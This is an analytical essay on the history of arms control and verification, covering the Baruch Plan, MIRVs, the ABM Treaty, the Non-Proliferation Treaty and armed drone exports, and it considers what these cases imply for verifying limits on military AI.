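Leaders often cite distrust as a reason to refuse limits. In July 2026, for instance, the National Institute for Public Policy argued that China favours international arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. But a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it, so Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states don't simply agree to enough inspection.

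One explanation, which Lamberth and Scharre borrowed from earlier work, is that inspectors checking for cheating may also learn how to attack the places they visit. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the state being watched will keep the deal if

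[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is if it gets the weapon than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

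Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 15, G is 50 and k is 1. The temptation to cheat is then 9 and the expected loss from cheating is 3 + 12τ, so the other side needs at least a 50% chance of detecting it. If satellites and spies provide only a 30% chance, the deal also needs inspectors, who might see dangerous secrets too. The two states could agree on a detection chance between 50% and 60% if inspections exposed such secrets only above 60%, but they could not reach a deal if inspections exposed them at 40%.

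In the model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust prevents agreement only when states also fear what else inspectors might learn.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate that office thoroughly without learning how to get at him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide.

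Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections, in part because they would have revealed how poorly stocked its forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

A state with a technological lead has an additional reason to fear inspectors, who may learn how to copy its technology. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check limits on intermediate-range missiles. American policymakers later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies. For the final treaty they devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that showed whether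 a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides also came to think that narrower inspections were less risky, and they signed the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman do not think that a belief in one's own superiority can explain the rarity of arms control, because a state that wants superiority should prefer to keep it more cheaply through an agreement that preserves its advantage. This is a fair objection, but such an agreement requires the other side to accept an inferior position, which Soviet leaders would not do. The two sides must also agree roughly on how long the advantage would otherwise last. The three settings that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the danger of inspection is clearly important, but a leader's overconfidence can also play a part.

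### Civilian uses and software

Most military technologies also have civilian uses, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue can make limits harder to agree on. If a weapon looks like its civilian counterpart, other states need closer monitoring to detect a violation. That monitoring exposes more secrets when the technology is used across much of the armed forces and the economy. They argue that agreement is therefore most likely for weapons that are easy to recognise and have few other uses.

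| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Needs spying or restricted inspections: warships |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Needs intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Very poor prospects: drones, cyber weapons |

Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their civilian nuclear programme. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and the officials saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

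Satellites were once easier to limit than they are now. In the 1960s they did only a few jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a Soviet nuclear weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

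A technology may become harder to limit as people find more uses for it, which gives a leader another reason not to wait. But a technology can also become easier to limit. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, while talks in the early 1970s succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had become easier to tell apart from civilian space rockets, because armed forces had moved their missiles into silos while the space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. The two changes happened at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

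Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies and found agreements on most kinds, but almost none on those that were both hard to recognise and widely used, a group of only five. States did agree to a treaty on one of the five, biotechnology, but that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no effective means of verification.

Software has both problems. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance, because they are not large physical objects that look different from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe predict that controls on military AI will fail for similar reasons. The signs of a system's military purpose would be deep in its code, and an inspector who saw the code might learn about many other weapons and commercial products. This argument is plausible, but their data support it less than it might seem, because Vaynman and Volpe left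 out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as roughly that kind of technology.

Fujimoto (2026) is more hopeful and thinks decades of controlling chemical, biological and nuclear weapons offer useful precedents for verifying limits on AI and separating permitted uses from forbidden ones. The sensor at the missile factory is perhaps the most relevant precedent, because it checked for one thing and revealed little else. An equivalent for software would have to confirm, for example, that a drone's program cannot choose its own targets, without revealing how the drone navigates or avoids jamming.

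Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. Other states can often observe an attack without seeing the code behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done. A leading state may also find limits on use easier to accept, because it can keep its systems and its secrets.

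## What did American nuclear leads achieve?

The United States was the only state with an atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, which is the strongest lead a state can have. Around 1970 it led by about four years in missiles that carry several warheads. Neither lead resulted in limits on the weapon concerned. The best example of an American weapon bringing about Soviet restraint is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, but the Soviet Union had been the first to build such a system.

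### Two views of the atomic monopoly

In April 1945, three months before the first nuclear test, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that if the United States continued to lead, it would be much safer, with "the chances of preserving world peace greatly increased". Much of his plan aimed to keep the bomb from others. He wanted the United States and Britain to control the world's available uranium and thorium. The two governments had already set up a $25 million trust to buy the ores and had made an agreement with Belgium covering the richest known deposits, in the Congo. Groves also wanted better bombs and enough research to stay ahead. His list of postwar tasks did not include an agreement with the Soviet Union.

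Henry Stimson, who received that memorandum, reached a different view. Five months later, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he urged a direct approach to Moscow as soon as politics allowed. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others. The three countries might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. Stimson opposed taking the idea to an international conference first, because he thought Soviet leaders would not take the small states there seriously.

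Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring the Soviet bomb a little sooner. He thought it riskier to negotiate on other matters with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", since that would deepen Soviet distrust and speed up the Soviet programme. Still, he called America's role in creating the bomb "a most potent lever" for getting its proposals accepted. But he had concluded that the lever could not force political change inside the Soviet Union, and that the United States had to use the lever soon.

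How soon depended on how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the wartime science effort, had said in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The experts who advised Stimson estimated four to twenty years. Groves thought that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium ore and the industry to make up for it, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, argued in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that American policy should start from the fact that, even on the most optimistic estimate, the monopoly would end within twenty years.

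James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, hoped to benefit from the monopoly without giving it up. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* says that he went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make Soviet negotiators more amenable. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference made little progress, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. One failed conference doesn't prove much, but the threat had an obvious weakness, since nobody believed that the United States would destroy a Soviet city over the wording of a peace treaty with Romania.

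Stimson presented his plan to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office, and won little support. Much of the discussion was about whether to share information about the bomb, which was not the core of his proposal. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Even a president who agreed with Stimson would have had trouble getting the plan through Congress.

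### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose to negotiate through the United Nations, against Stimson's advice. Vannevar Bush drafted a three-stage plan: opening laboratories, then exchanging practical information under inspection, then limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. Britain and Canada accepted its substance, so the United States wrote most of the first draft. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, but insisted that on security matters it answer to the Security Council, where Moscow could veto whatever plan resulted.

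The American proposal began as a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan. The consultants did not think inspectors could catch cheating if every country ran its own uranium mines and plants for making bomb-grade material, so they proposed that a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own them all. Any country with its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the mine was for. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. It would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could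 turn into a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman appointed to present the plan, changed it before doing so in June 1946. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* identifies one major change, which was that violators would face certain punishment that no country could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he returned mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan that reversed the order of the steps.

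| Plan | First step | When American bombs would go | Punishing violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | All three governments stop making bombs | Impounded once all three agree on use | Not specified |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | The authority starts up and states begin sharing information | At the end | Not specified |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Survey of Soviet resources | After controls are working | No veto |
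| Gromyko, June 1946 | A treaty bans the bomb | Within three months | National courts, and the veto stays |

The order of the steps determined who took the risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its progress, and American ignorance of its uranium. Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. An invented example shows how much trust this required. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 20 if the United States eventually gave up its bombs, but lose 10 if it revealed its mines and plants and the United States then stopped. If q is the chance that the United States would finish, joining was worth

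20q − 10(1 − q) = 30q − 10.

Joining had a positive expected value for the Soviet Union if q was above one third. But if refusing and building its own bomb was worth 8, it should have joined only if q was above 60%. Gromyko's plan created the reverse problem for Washington, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for Soviet ones.

Baruch put most of his effort into abolishing the veto, which probably mattered less. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was vital, so he had little room to give way.

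On 31 December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The monopoly may have helped win those votes, although most members were friendly to Washington anyway. The plan was useless without the Soviet Union, which could veto it in the Security Council.

### Would an earlier or fairer offer have worked?

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and criticised Washington for relying on UN forums instead of engaging Moscow at the highest level. Stimson's offer would have avoided both faults. It asked the same of each side, and it would have reached Stalin before the disputes of early 1946 over Iran and Soviet spying.

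However, Stimson's memorandum did not explain how anyone would verify the halt. That omission would have suited Stalin but made the offer much harder to defend in Washington, and adding inspectors to reassure Congress would have alarmed Moscow. The Acheson-Lilienthal report is no better evidence that a fairer plan was available. It left the handover of American bombs until the end, as Baruch's plan did, and did not say when the United States would stop making them. If the Soviet Union objected mainly to the order of the steps, Baruch only worsened a problem that the report already had.

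There is also good evidence that Stalin would have refused any offer. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote to Truman. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Gromyko had no doubt, forty years later, that Stalin would have insisted on having his own bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government wanted to pursue its policies without any outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

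Soviet cables complicate this a little, because they show that in November 1946 Stalin approved Molotov's suggestion to include permanent international inspection in the Soviet proposal. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Molotov suggested the change after American delegates attacked the Soviet position for lacking any provision for control. It was a sensible way to win the public argument while the Soviet Union secretly built a bomb. The Wilson Center cautions that such attention to the proposal's wording doesn't mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

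Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin never faced an American government he believed was willing to disarm, so it is hard to judge how he would have responded to one. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it, and they doubt that better policymaking would have changed the outcome. They warn, though, that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. An early offer would probably have failed too, but if Stimson and Patterson were right that the Soviet bomb was coming anyway, the United States would have lost little by making the offer.

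Zaidi and Dafoe think parity between the United States and the Soviet Union in both nuclear and conventional forces is one of the few changes that might have made agreement possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) similarly argues that Stalin, close to having his own bomb, would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly. If so, the American lead was one of the reasons the two states reached no agreement.

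### The Soviet test

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how American intelligence became more confident that the US nuclear monopoly would last as the monopoly neared its end. In October 1946 analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. In July 1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, four years after Hiroshima.

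Groves's policy of buying up the world's uranium contributed to this mistake. The Soviet Union was short of high-grade ore, so the policy probably made its work harder. But American analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and did not know that Soviet miners were already using poorer deposits in the Urals. They also discounted contrary evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Nobody needed that much pure calcium except to make uranium metal, and it was enough for perhaps 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore. A leading state that tries to deny a rival a material has to guess how well it is succeeding, and in this case the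 guess also determined how urgent negotiations seemed.

The monopoly had some military value. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the United States had discharged nearly 7 million soldiers by April 1946 and relied on the bomb to make up for having fewer troops in Europe. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack there, if Stalin was considering one. But Wu argues that it was too powerful to be useful in the smaller contests of those years, and communist governments took power across Eastern Europe while the monopoly lasted.

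Some people wanted to use the American nuclear lead to coerce the Soviet Union. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. But the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe in response. The American public was also tired of war, and officials who expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s saw no need to hurry.

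### The lead in multiple warheads

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had large missile forces, but the United States was ahead in developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that travel on one missile and then separate to hit different targets. President Johnson authorised their development in 1965. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, revealed the programme two years later and claimed "a substantial lead" over the Soviet Union, according to a history of the debate by the Stimson Center, a think tank. Officials said the extra warheads would overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The warheads also let the United States aim at more targets without building more missiles.

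MIRVs threatened the stability that Schelling had wanted arms control to protect. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 silos. With eight warheads on each, it can destroy all 1,000 silos by firing 250 missiles and still have 750 left. Both sides then have a reason to fire first in a crisis. This example is simplified, but American officials made similar calculations. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, found that in 1969 the US arms control agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on its large SS-9 missile by 1978. An official on Henry Kissinger's staff reported that 400 of these missiles would let the Soviet Union aim 3,200 accurate warheads at an American force of about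 1,000 silos.

The best time to stop MIRVs was before the tests were finished. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but afterwards only an inspector could tell a missile with several warheads from a missile with one. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. By June 1969 it had conducted seven tests on its land-based missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, proposed that both sides "stop where we are" by freezing missile launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. President Nixon forbade him to offer this to the Soviet Union. The Senate then voted 72 to 6 for a non-binding resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

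In April 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), each side proposed a MIRV ban that suited its position in the race.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American version would have let the United States, which had almost finished testing, stockpile MIRVs that the Soviet Union could not even test. It also required inspectors, whom Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet version would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and the United States would have had no way to check whether Soviet factories were making MIRVs or existing missiles carried them. Smith later wrote that a cynic might suspect the two governments of working together to keep MIRVs.

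Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, designed the American offer to fail because they needed to satisfy Congress without losing the weapon. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, gave the same account in his memoirs. In *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon quotes Dobrynin's recollection that Kissinger joked the Soviet side was very smart to suggest banning something it didn't have. Krepon writes that the American conditions also included inspecting Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and dismantling early-warning radars.

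For a serious offer to work, the United States had to be able to verify a MIRV ban, and opponents doubted that it could. The Soviet Union had already tested the SS-9 with three warheads that could not be aimed separately, and the Pentagon's research director warned that the Soviets might deploy a MIRVed version without further flights. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), thinks the United States could have monitored a ban on further flight tests without inspectors, and an official advisory committee told Nixon so at the time. The case that a ban could have been verified is fairly strong for 1969 and gets weaker with each American test.

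It is less clear that Moscow would have agreed to a MIRV ban. Soviet negotiators did not raise MIRVs in the exploratory talks of late 1969, although Smith thought they might have been waiting for the Americans to do so. American intelligence had already seen signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to accept them too. Nobody can rule out that Moscow would have agreed, because the United States never made an offer that it could plausibly have accepted.

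The United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles in 1970. The Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, so the American lead lasted about four years, as the atomic monopoly had. The lead brought a temporary advantage in warheads. In 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that MIRVs gave the United States about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700, even though the agreement signed that year allowed the Soviet Union more missiles. Kissinger later described MIRVs as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was deploying each year. A president who expected the Soviet build-up to continue regardless had a reasonable case for keeping MIRVs.

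The advantage disappeared because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. Once the Soviet Union had MIRVs, it added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, and American planners worried that a first strike could destroy most of their silos. American submarines would have survived, so the United States could still have retaliated. But its missiles in silos had become more vulnerable, partly because of a technology in which the United States had led.

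Nixon's officials had sometimes defended MIRVs as something to trade later, but by the time they tried, they had little to trade with. In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two sides agreed in outline to a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, which allowed many thousands of warheads.

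The next month Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what "a MIRVed world" would mean. That remark may mislead, because in July 1970 he had sent Nixon a memorandum explaining how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American missiles. He knew the danger and accepted it, partly because he and Nixon hoped to regain nuclear superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. This was another case of the timing problem, but here some of the leading state's own officials had described it accurately in advance.

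### The ABM Treaty as a bargain

Missile defences turned out differently. The Soviet Union began building a system around Moscow in the mid-1960s, before the United States had one. At a June 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to begin talks on strategic weapons, but Kosygin kept changing the subject. Johnson then approved a limited American system. In 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a modified version meant mainly to protect American missile fields. Safeguard was planned to have 12 sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptors, and it survived in the Senate that August only because the vice president broke a tie.

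The Soviet attitude changed. When American negotiators suggested in April 1970 that each side defend only its capital, the Soviet delegation quickly agreed, and soon proposed a separate treaty on defences. Kissinger refused because he thought that if defences were settled first, the United States would lose its means of slowing the Soviet missile build-up. Moscow held out until April 1971, when Dobrynin accepted that the two sides could discuss limits on offensive missiles before they finished the ABM agreement. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each state one site around its capital and one around a missile field, and a five-year Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers.

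On the favourable reading, an American programme that worried the Soviet Union led it to accept a limit on its defences, which Kosygin had not been ready to discuss in 1967. The programme also helped secure a freeze on Soviet launchers at a time when the Soviet Union was adding them quickly and the United States was not. Kissinger obtained the freeze by making it a condition of the treaty Moscow wanted. The American threat to build was also credible, because Congress had funded the first sites.

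There are several reasons to doubt that the lead did this. Soviet leaders had wanted to reach parity in offensive missiles before they negotiated, and they reached it at about the same time as Safeguard appeared, so either parity or Safeguard could explain why they were more willing to talk in 1970 than in 1967. They also wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences. The freeze required only modest concessions from them, since it allowed them 1,607 land-based missiles to America's 1,054 and did not limit MIRVs.

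The United States also gave up less than it seemed to. A few hundred interceptors would not have protected much against the thousands of warheads the Soviet Union was expected to have, and the Senate might have cancelled later sites anyway. Nixon also did not treat Safeguard simply as something to trade. When the chief Soviet negotiator raised a complete ban on missile defences in July 1971, Nixon stopped Smith from pursuing it. Krepon says that neither side cashed in its bargaining chips during SALT I. That seems too strong, since the United States accepted a tight limit on a programme it was building, but the treaty ended up close to what both governments already preferred.

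The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is reasonable evidence that a programme a rival fears can help bring about an agreement, as one did with intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. It is weaker evidence that being ahead helps, because the Soviet Union had fielded a system first, the American one was mostly a plan, and the two states were roughly equal in the missiles that mattered most. The limits lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, when it had better technology and a much weaker rival.

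### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most lasting control on nuclear weapons let both superpowers keep theirs. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and American and Soviet leaders expected more states to follow. The Soviets feared a West German bomb above all. The Americans feared that new nuclear states could drag the United States into a war or make its promises to protect allies seem unnecessary.

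The main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty was an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that permitted the force, and the United States let the plan lapse. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature the next year. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear plants. In return, the nuclear states promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

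The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which Summerscales describes as a weaker successor to the authority in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The agency inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. The Soviet Union at first rejected the American initiative that led to the agency, calling it propaganda meant to preserve Western dominance. It had come to support the agency's inspections by the late 1960s, when they mainly restricted other countries.

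The Biden White House later cited the nonproliferation regime as a precedent for American leadership in AI. The comparison has some merit. The United States had more than three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1967, and its promises to defend West Germany and Japan made it easier for them to give up the idea of a bomb. But the United States had been much further ahead in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected its Baruch Plan. The main difference was that the Non-Proliferation Treaty confirmed the Soviet Union's place among the nuclear states, which the Baruch Plan would have denied it.

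Joint sponsorship by the United States and the Soviet Union also helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a way that a single leader could not have. Each could put pressure on its own allies, and a state that wanted help with a bomb could not easily play one superpower off against the other. Their influence was weakest over governments that depended on neither. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

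A state therefore does not need to lead alone to decide who else gets a dangerous technology, and for nuclear weapons, leading alone was not enough. In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union shared a lead over almost everyone else. This gave them the means and a shared reason to restrict others, but put much less pressure on them to limit themselves. Within two years of the treaty's signing, the United States was deploying MIRVs.

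## Can a leader decide who gets the technology, and on what terms?

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union could deny most countries help with building a nuclear bomb. Most later technologies have had more suppliers. A state that leads in armed drones or AI can often delay others by refusing to sell to them, although they may find another supplier. It has much less say over how others use the technology, because buyers may ignore the terms of sale.

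### The American lead in armed drones

The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001. In 2012 Israel and Britain were still the only other states known to have used armed drones in combat, but officials expected more to follow. In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, Brennan (2012), President Obama's chief counterterrorism adviser, argued that the United States had to use drones responsibly if it wanted others to do the same. He warned that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow", and that some of those nations would not share American interests or care as much about civilians (WAMC, *John Brennan Delivers Speech on Drone Ethics*, 2012).

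Listeners disagreed about what precedent Brennan was setting. Lawfare's *John Brennan's Speech* welcomed his rules and expected them to help limit other countries' use of drones. Human Rights Watch's *US Targeted Killing Policy Disregards Human Rights Law* (2012) objected to his legal defence of killing anyone who was "part of" al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force, even far from a recognisable battlefield. Human Rights Watch thought this covered people whom the laws of war do not allow a state to attack.

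Zenko and Kreps (2014), in *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation*, warned that the longer the United States delayed, the less influence it would have over the rules for armed drones. They estimated that it had carried out 473 targeted killings outside battlefields since 2002, about 98% of them with drones. Officials had professed a "strong preference" for capturing suspects since September 2011, but Zenko and Kreps knew of only three capture attempts in that time, compared with 194 drone strikes. The administration also would not name all the groups it was targeting, so it was in a weak position to ask other governments to name their targets.

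Zenko and Kreps thought there was still time. An American-style strike needed good intelligence, satellite communications and extensive engineering, and Russia, France and Italy had not managed to combine these. An attacker also needed airfields near the target. The United States had them in places such as Djibouti because it offered host governments aid and security commitments, and few other states could do the same.

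Washington had weak control over the supply of drones. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime normally refuse to export any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The founders set that limit in 1987 with nuclear-capable missiles in mind, and a lighter drone can still kill people across a border. China, Israel and Iran were not members. The Bush administration tried to update the language on drones in 2005 but could not get the required consensus. Between 2005 and 2012, Israel exported $4.6 billion worth of drone systems, mostly unarmed, while the United States exported less than $3 billion worth. The United States had refused to sell its larger drones to Pakistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and China had reportedly sold smaller armed drones to Pakistan and the Emirates.

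### Conditions of sale and rival suppliers

Zenko and Kreps wanted Washington to sell its most capable drones only to states that would protect civilians, explain how they used the drones, settle border disputes peacefully and not pass the technology on. They suggested that Italy, a close ally, should lease a few first and buy them only after a period of monitoring. Leasing suits a supplier that cares how its drones are used, because the supplier can take them back.

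In February 2015 the State Department adopted a similar policy. Buyers of armed drones had to promise to obey international law, to use force only when they had a lawful basis, and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. In October 2016 the United States and more than forty other states issued a joint declaration on exporting and using armed drones. They affirmed that international law applied, and that exporters should consider a buyer's record and be open about their sales. The declaration had no legal force, and China, Israel and Russia did not join.

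By then buyers had alternatives. China sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Nigeria, among others. Jordan bought Chinese drones after Washington refused to sell it American ones, though it put them up for sale a few years later. Turkey built its own. Zenko and Kreps had already noted about 24 types of Turkish drone in use or development in 2014, four of them for combat. One of Turkey's drones, the Bayraktar TB2, was used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and its maker has since signed export contracts with more than thirty countries. Turkey belongs to the missile regime, but the regime's strictest part does not cover the TB2 because it carries far less than 500 kilograms.

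Counts of who has armed drones vary, mainly because researchers disagree about how small a drone to include. The 2019 figures below are from work by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, and the shares of recent sales are from a 2024 dataset by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

| Date | States with armed drones | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 (the United States, Israel and Britain) | The United States supplied Britain |
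| 2014 | At least 5, with China and Iran | China had reportedly begun to export |
| 2019 | About 20 | China supplied more than half of the newcomers |
| Sales since 2018 | Still rising | Turkey about 65%, China 26%, the United States 8% |

American conditions had so little force because a leader's power to set terms depends on how much better its product is than the next best one on offer. Suppose a government values an American drone at 10 and a Chinese one at 7, after allowing for price. It will accept American conditions only if they reduce the American drone's value to it by less than 3. If the Chinese drone improves to 9, the government will buy the Chinese drone if the conditions reduce the American one's value by more than 1. A leader may therefore have little power over terms even if nobody else can match its product.

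### Did the United States sell too few drones, or use too many?

One reading of this history is that American restraint gave the market to other sellers. The Trump administration took this view and loosened the export rules in 2018. In 2020 it decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as outside the strictest category. If Washington had sold to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia early on, it would have had spare parts, software and training to withhold. Some officials had made a similar argument to Zenko and Kreps, saying that sales would let the United States promote responsible use through monitoring.

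Customers that the United States refused did go elsewhere, and refusal may have encouraged Turkey to become a supplier, though Turkey already had a large programme. It is less clear that selling would have changed how buyers behaved. Saudi Arabia bombed Yemen from 2015 with American aircraft and bombs, which also came with conditions, and killed many civilians. To enforce such conditions, a supplier has to be willing to lose the customer, and Washington held back deliveries only occasionally because it wanted to keep Saudi Arabia as a partner.

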